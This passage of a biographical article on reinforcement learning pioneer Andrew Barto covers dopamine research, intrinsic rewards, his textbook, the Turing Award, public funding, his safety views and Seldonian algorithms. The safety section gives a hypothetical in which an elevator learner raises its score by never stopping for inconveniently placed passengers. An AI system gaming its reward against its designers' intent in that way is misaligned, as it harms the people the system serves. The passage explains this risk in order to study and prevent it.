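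Barto and Sutton knew nothing about dopamine cells when they did their early work, so nobody had fitted the algorithm to these recordings. But the match is not pure coincidence, because they had drawn on animal experiments. In a 1981 article in *Psychological Review*, written after they consulted the UMass psychologist John Moore, they extended the standard model of conditioning, which ignored the timing of events within a trial.

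Barto was among the first to describe the match in print. In his 1995 chapter, he called the critic's behavior "remarkably similar" to that of the dopamine cells. He proposed that their bursts both correct the brain's predictions of reward, as in the critic, and strengthen or weaken its tendencies to act, as in the actor. In a companion chapter with James Houk and J. L. Adams, he suggested how this might work in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help to select actions. Barto also warned against equating the actor with the whole animal, because the critic is inside the animal too, and a brain probably has many such systems, only some of which control its movements directly.

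Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague made the connection widely known with a 1997 article in *Science*. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that Barto was "a key part" of getting it right, while Barto said in the same interview that it is "really obvious when you see the data". Both can be true, because few people in the early 1990s knew both the data and the algorithm. In a 2019 article, Barto wrote that neuroscientists now almost universally accept that dopamine bursts carry errors in the prediction of reward. He was more cautious about whether these are specifically temporal-difference errors, but said the evidence supports this.

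None of this confirms Klopf's theory that each neuron seeks reward for itself. Schultz's recordings show what signal dopamine cells send, but not how the neurons that receive it change. A receiving neuron might only be learning to predict reward, like the critic, without acting to get more of it. The actor is closer to Klopf's idea, because in Barto's version a connection in the actor changes only if its input was active, the neuron's action was selected over the alternatives, and a dopamine signal followed.

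Vivek Athalye and colleagues came closer to testing Klopf's idea in 2018. They monitored groups of neurons in mice and triggered dopamine release whenever a group produced a chosen pattern of activity, and the pattern became more frequent. Barto thinks this makes the idea more plausible but accepts that there are other explanations, since a group of neurons could learn this way even if no single neuron was seeking reward.

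### Rewards from within

In most applications of reinforcement learning, a designer decides what earns a reward, but an animal's brain has to produce its own reward signals. On his web page, *Andrew G. Barto*, Barto argues that some of these signals reward activities an animal does for their own sake, such as play or exploration. These intrinsic rewards may have no immediate practical use, but they lead the learner to acquire knowledge and skills that will be useful later.

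Singh, Barto and Nuttapong Chentanez tested this idea in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They simulated a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey. The learner could move an eye, a hand and a marker, and use the objects it found. The monkey cried out only if the bell rang while the music was on and the room was dark. To make it cry out, the learner had to turn on the light to find the right block, start the music, turn off the light and kick the ball into the bell. Random actions would very rarely complete these steps in order.

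The learner received an intrinsic reward for unexpected changes in light or sound. The reward was proportional to 1 − p, where p was the probability that its current model gave to what happened. A result given a 10 percent chance therefore brought a reward proportional to 0.9, which fell to 0.05 once the learner had come to predict that result with 95 percent certainty. As a result, it practiced the light switch until the reward had shrunk, then moved on to something else. It stored each skill as an option of the kind Precup had studied. When the experimenters also gave a reward for making the monkey cry out, a learner with intrinsic rewards mastered the task much faster than one without them, because it could combine skills it already had.

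The playroom was small, and the experimenters helped the learner considerably by deciding in advance that changes in light and sound were interesting. Barto, Singh and Richard Lewis later asked where such preferences come from and looked to evolution for an answer, as Barto and Sutton had done when they restated Klopf's theory.

### The textbook

Sutton was back at UMass from 1995 to 1998 as what he called an "unpaid, part-time" senior research scientist, and while there he and Barto wrote *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, which MIT Press published in 1998. In Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner*, Sutton recalled that they had already decided reinforcement learning should be a field, and then thought, "let's write a book and make it a field". They wanted readers from every related discipline to be able to follow the book, so they explained the main ideas and algorithms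 simply and left out a rigorous formal treatment.

Barto and Sutton began the second edition of their textbook in 2012, the year Barto retired, and published it in 2018 at about twice the length. They reorganized the book to introduce the methods first on problems small enough for a table with an entry for every state, before moving on to approximations such as neural networks. They added long chapters on psychology and neuroscience, including a section on Klopf's hedonistic neurons. They removed the case study on elevators and added ones on Atari games, the wagers of IBM's *Jeopardy!* program Watson, and the Go programs AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero. The last chapter discusses the future effects of reinforcement learning on society. Barto and Sutton did not try to cover the whole field, which had grown too large, and they favored methods that need little computation and can learn without a model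 of the world.

By 2025 other publications had cited the book between 70,000 and 80,000 times, depending on the source. Some of those citations reflect the success of programs such as AlphaGo, which brought many new researchers into the field and would have done so without a textbook. But the book was the standard introduction for these newcomers. In August 2024, 550 researchers came to Amherst for the first Reinforcement Learning Conference. Niekum, one of its organizers, told UMass Amherst that the university was the birthplace of the modern computational approach to the subject, "thanks in large part to Andrew Barto".

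## Honors, the Turing Award and Barto's public statements in retirement

Most of Barto's major honors came late. In 2004 he received the Neural Network Society Pioneer Award from the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers. The award is for early ideas that later shaped the study of neural networks, and the pole-balancing paper was 21 years old by then. After he retired, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave him its 2017 Award for Research Excellence for his work on the theory and applications of reinforcement learning. In 2019 he received the UMass Neurosciences Lifetime Achievement Award, although he writes on his web page that he makes "no claims to being either a psychologist or a neuroscientist". He is also a Fellow of the IEEE and of the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

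### The Turing Award

On 5 March 2025, ACM named Barto and Sutton winners of the 2024 Turing Award "for developing the conceptual and algorithmic foundations of reinforcement learning" (ACM, 2025). It credited them with formulating reinforcement learning as a general problem. Because the learner doesn't need to know the probabilities and rewards in advance, the same algorithms can work on a wide range of tasks.

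ACM also credited the two, "jointly and with others", with many of the basic algorithms. Besides temporal-difference learning, it named policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose action A pays 5 points on average and action B pays 8. A learner that picks B with probability p earns

5(1 − p) + 8p = 5 + 3p

on average, so every increase in p pays. The learner doesn't know the 3, but it can estimate the slope from the rewards it receives and shift its probabilities uphill. ACM's list continues with the use of neural networks to represent what a learner has learned, and with designs that combine learning and planning. In those designs, the learner builds a model of its surroundings from experience and then uses the model to plan. The last item is the textbook, which ACM considered perhaps as influential as the algorithms.

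ACM traces the idea of a machine that learns from rewards to Turing's 1950 paper, while Barto found it in a 1948 report. ACM also says that reinforcement learning best explains a wide range of findings about dopamine in the human brain. Barto has been more cautious about that claim, and the recordings that began the discussion of dopamine and reinforcement learning came from monkeys.

ACM acknowledged that the practical successes depended on more than Barto and Sutton's work. Most came in the last fifteen years, after researchers combined reinforcement learning with the deep neural networks for which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun had won the 2018 award. ACM's examples include AlphaGo, a robot hand that learned in simulation to solve a real Rubik's Cube, and better algorithms for multiplying matrices. Another is ChatGPT, which OpenAI trained partly by reinforcement learning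 from human feedback, a method in which people's judgments of a model's answers supply the reward. The people judging don't have to write the ideal answer, just as the critics in Barto's film example don't have to know how to make a better film.

"It's not just us," Barto told Communications of the ACM, crediting his students and other researchers. The award came with $1 million from Google, which Barto and Sutton shared. Neither had firm plans for the money at the time. Barto hoped to fund fellowships for graduate students at UMass, and Sutton expected to give his half to an institute he had co-founded to let young scientists work on basic questions.

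A second joint award followed within months. According to UMass Amherst's *Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton Receive 2026 IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award* (2025), the IEEE chose them for their "contributions to reinforcement learning and artificial intelligence". The award is for computing inspired by biology or language, which suits work that began with a theory of the neuron. Rosenblatt's name is less apt, since his perceptron was one of the error-correcting networks that drew researchers away from learning by reward.

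### The case for public funding

Barto used the attention to argue for government support of basic research. In his 2025 essay in Communications of the ACM, he argues that research faces Holland's dilemma between exploitation and exploration. Applied research exploits what scientists already know, while basic research explores. He concludes that funding agencies need to pay for a mix of the two, either within one agency or across several.

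Barto also reasons that nobody can fully anticipate what exploration will find, so a funder can't sensibly demand a particular product in advance. His own sponsors asked only for reports. He believes his first project could only have been funded as basic research, because Klopf's theory was so far from the mainstream of both neuroscience and artificial intelligence.

Barto's remaining premise is that reinforcement learning came out of this funding and now has uses in healthcare, transportation, finance, robotics and many other fields. He concludes that exploration, in the form of basic research, drives technological progress, and he calls the history of reinforcement learning "a convincing demonstration" of this.

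Barto's example is a single success, and he is writing about it because it succeeded. Suppose an agency funds 100 unusual theories at $1 million each, and 99 of them lead nowhere. If the last one eventually brings benefits worth $500 million, the program has returned five times its cost. If it brings $20 million, the program has lost $80 million. Readers can't judge the whole program from the successful project without a record of the other projects, which Barto does not provide. Funding agencies don't usually advertise their failures. NSF announced the Turing Award with a headline about having funded Barto's "research journey".

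So the case is weaker evidence than Barto claims, but it does show that money spent on an odd theory, with no product in view, can pay off enormously. If the returns on research are very uneven, which seems likely, a few successes this large could cover the cost of many failures. An agency that cut every odd-looking project would then lose most of the benefit. The argument doesn't establish how much to spend, though. Holland's dilemma gives a reason to explore some of the time, but a learner that explores too much also does badly.

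Anyone arguing for federal funding in particular also has to show that companies would not have paid for the same work, and the evidence for that is mixed. Barto's project began 39 years before AlphaGo's first famous victory, and few companies would wait that long. But companies did pay for some of the exploration. Samuel wrote his checkers program at IBM, and Sutton spent nine years after UMass at the research laboratory of GTE, a telephone company, working mainly on machine learning. By the time GTE hired him, though, public money had already paid for temporal-difference learning.

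Barto has urged young computer scientists to learn what earlier researchers did. In 2013 he told a mostly young audience at Princeton that he had once worried he was only reinventing the wheel. He said this anxiety should not stop them, but "if you do reinvent the wheel, please call it a wheel". He also advises young computer scientists to follow their own interests regardless of what the rest of the field thinks. He admits that this is difficult, and he had several years of secure funding in which to do it.

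### Unsafe ways to earn reward

Barto's fullest statement on safety closes his 2019 article in *AI Magazine*. Anyone who applies reinforcement learning has to choose a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action. This function defines the learner's goal, and the learner will pursue that goal even if it differs from what the designer intended. Barto compares this to the myth of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. He also cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1964 of a magic that "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for".

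Take, for example, the elevators that Barto studied with Crites. If the designers had added a passenger's waiting time to the total only when the passenger boarded, a car could have improved its score by never stopping for someone on an inconvenient floor, because that person's wait would never have been counted.

Barto worries about this much less when the learning happens in a simulation, as it had in the best-known successes up to 2019. A program that discovers a terrible way to play Go only loses a game. In the physical world, a learner can do harm while it is still exploring, and the behavior it settles on may also be harmful. Training in simulation removes only the first of these risks, so Barto wants just as much care when a system moves from a simulator into real use. But simulation is hard to give up. Brodsky's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*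 quotes him, in an interview after the award, as saying that learning in the world will take much longer because simulations run so much faster. A robot that learns by trial and error may also fall and break.

As a remedy, Barto says developers have "an obligation to adapt and extend best practices" from older kinds of engineering. Engineers and architects have used optimization for hundreds of years, and designers of automatic controls have always had to consider that a controller might fail catastrophically. His advice is sensible but may not go far enough. A bridge designer knows roughly what loads to expect and can add a margin of safety. On his web page, Barto warns that a learning agent may behave in unsafe ways its designers "never even thought of", and it is hard to know what margin would cover those. Asked about alignment, the problem of making AI systems act according to human values,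 he told Brodsky that it is "non-trivial" and added, "I don't have a prescription for it."

His sharpest public criticism appeared in the *Financial Times* in the week of the Turing Award. "Releasing software to millions of people without safeguards is not good engineering practice," he said, as quoted in Slashdot's *Turing Award Winners Sound Alarm on Hasty AI Deployment*. He compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. heise online's *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments* adds the complaint that AI companies are too interested in profits. TechSpot's *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development* reports that both men dismissed ChatGPT as a money-making machine that will never lead to human-level AI, but this is a secondhand summary of a joint interview and deserves less weight than Barto's own words about safeguards.

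At about the same time, Axios reported that Barto and Sutton both thought current fears about AI were overblown. This is compatible with the bridge remark, since someone can think the worst predictions are exaggerated and still object to how companies release their products. "Overblown" is also the reporter's word for both men's views. Axios then quotes Barto as saying that AI could improve many aspects of life, "assuming sufficient caution is taken". He seems more worried on his web page, where he mentions warnings that AI threatens societies and "even humanity itself", and adds, "This is certainly true for RL". But the danger he then describes is undesirable outcomes from careless deployment, so it is not clear how much of the larger warning he meant to endorse.

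In September 2025 he repeated to the University of Michigan that these systems can learn to do unexpected and sometimes negative things, and that people should be cautious. He was especially pleased that reinforcement learning was helping to improve the treatment of chronic diseases, where a doctor makes many decisions over time, each depending on the results of the last.

Barto's position in these remarks is consistent but limited. In them, he does not estimate the probability of a catastrophe, call for a pause in AI development or support a particular law. He criticizes companies over their safeguards and motives, but he has not specified which safeguards would be enough.

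### Algorithms that can decline to answer

Barto raised with Brodsky the idea of giving a learner several reward signals instead of one, as different parts of the brain probably receive different signals. With a single reward, a designer who cares about both speed and safety has to add them together, so a large enough gain in speed can make up for a loss of safety. Barto had already helped develop a way to keep the two separate.

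In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science*, Thomas, da Silva, Barto and colleagues (2019) proposed a framework for algorithms that let users define undesirable behavior and limit its probability. Thomas and da Silva are the former students who now run Barto's laboratory. The group calls these algorithms Seldonian, a name that Barto and three of his coauthors had introduced in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017). The name comes from Hari Seldon, an Isaac Asimov character who lives in a universe where fixed laws of robotics have failed to control machines, and who would probably have needed constraints stated as probabilities.

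An ordinary learning algorithm looks for the best solution. The Seldonian framework asks its designer to look for the best algorithm, among those that meet a condition:

maximize f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Here a is the algorithm, D is the data it receives, a(D) is the solution it returns, and f measures how good the algorithm is. For each kind of undesirable behavior, the user writes a function gᵢ that is above zero when a solution shows that behavior, and chooses the highest acceptable probability, δᵢ. If δᵢ is 0.05, the algorithm may return a solution that shows the behavior for at most 5 percent of the data sets it could receive. The condition applies to the algorithm because data are only a sample, and a solution that looks harmless on one sample may do harm when people use it.

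A Seldonian algorithm may return no solution if it has too little data to establish that any solution is acceptable. A common design splits the data in two, using the first part to find a promising candidate and the second to calculate how badly that candidate might behave, allowing for chance. The algorithm returns the candidate only if the result is acceptable.

In one experiment, the researchers used students' entrance exam scores to predict their grades during their first three semesters at university. UMass Amherst explains that a university could use such predictions to filter applicants, much as companies filter résumés. On data from 43,303 students, three standard methods predicted grades that were, on average, too high for men and too low for women. A university that relied on these methods would have treated women unfairly, but the Seldonian algorithms prevented this.

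To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose the university will accept a gap of at most 0.05 grade points between the average errors for men and women. The algorithm finds a candidate whose gap on the second part of the data is 0.03. With so few students, the true gap could plausibly be 0.04 larger, or 0.07, so the algorithm returns no solution. With sixteen times as many students, that margin shrinks to about 0.01. The true gap is then probably no more than 0.04, so the algorithm returns the candidate.

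After a refusal, the university still has to choose its students and must fall back on its previous method, which may be no fairer. The guarantee also depends on future applicants resembling those in the data. The researchers had not shown that the approach was ready for medicine. They also designed an algorithm to adjust insulin treatment for people with diabetes, but Stanford News (2019) reported that they were not ready to test it on real people.

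A more important limit for Barto's worry about unforeseen behavior is that a Seldonian algorithm constrains only the behavior its user has thought to define. If King Midas had asked for unlimited gold on the sole condition that his chair stay wooden, his food would still have turned to gold and he would have gone hungry. The approach still has an advantage over a single reward function, since it is often easier to say what a system must not do than to balance every goal in one number.

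### From Klopf's neurons to the Beijing address

Barto kept lecturing after the award. In October 2025 he gave a talk at Columbia University called "What is So Interesting About Reinforcement Learning?" According to Columbia Engineering's *Andrew G. Barto (University of Massachusetts Amherst, Turing Laureate)* (2025), he asked why an idea that goes back at least to Thorndike in 1898 now plays so many roles in AI.

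Barto expects the field to move toward systems in which many learners interact, each with its own rewards. He told Communications of the ACM that learners might reward one another for progress toward a common goal. Learners with different goals could also come into conflict, a difficulty his group met in the 1990s when its learners played the prisoner's dilemma inconsistently against each other. Barto thinks such systems could matter for economics and game theory. They also relate to Klopf's hypothesis that each neuron is a reinforcement learner and the brain a society of them, possibly with different goals. Barto described the hypothesis to Brodsky and admitted that it remains "unusual".

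"I don't see the utility of making human-level intelligence a goal," Barto told Brodsky, distinguishing building a machine with such intelligence from trying to understand how human intelligence works. Sutton disagrees about the goal, and told Axios that the arrival of new minds that had not evolved biologically would be "a pivotal moment for our planet".

On 12 June 2026 Barto spoke by video at the opening of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference. He discussed what intelligence that develops through interaction means for the next generation of AI, according to the Chinese news report *第八届北京智源大会召开* (Shen Chunlei, 2026). *Turing Award winners speak at Beijing AI conference* (Liu Sitong, 2026) reports that Barto said reinforcement learning and neural networks both began as hypotheses about how the brain works, and that their histories had been linked from the start.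 He predicted that reinforcement learning would be central to truly autonomous AI systems that improve themselves. He also suggested that the next advances may come from combining deep reinforcement learning with recent findings about the brain's reward system.
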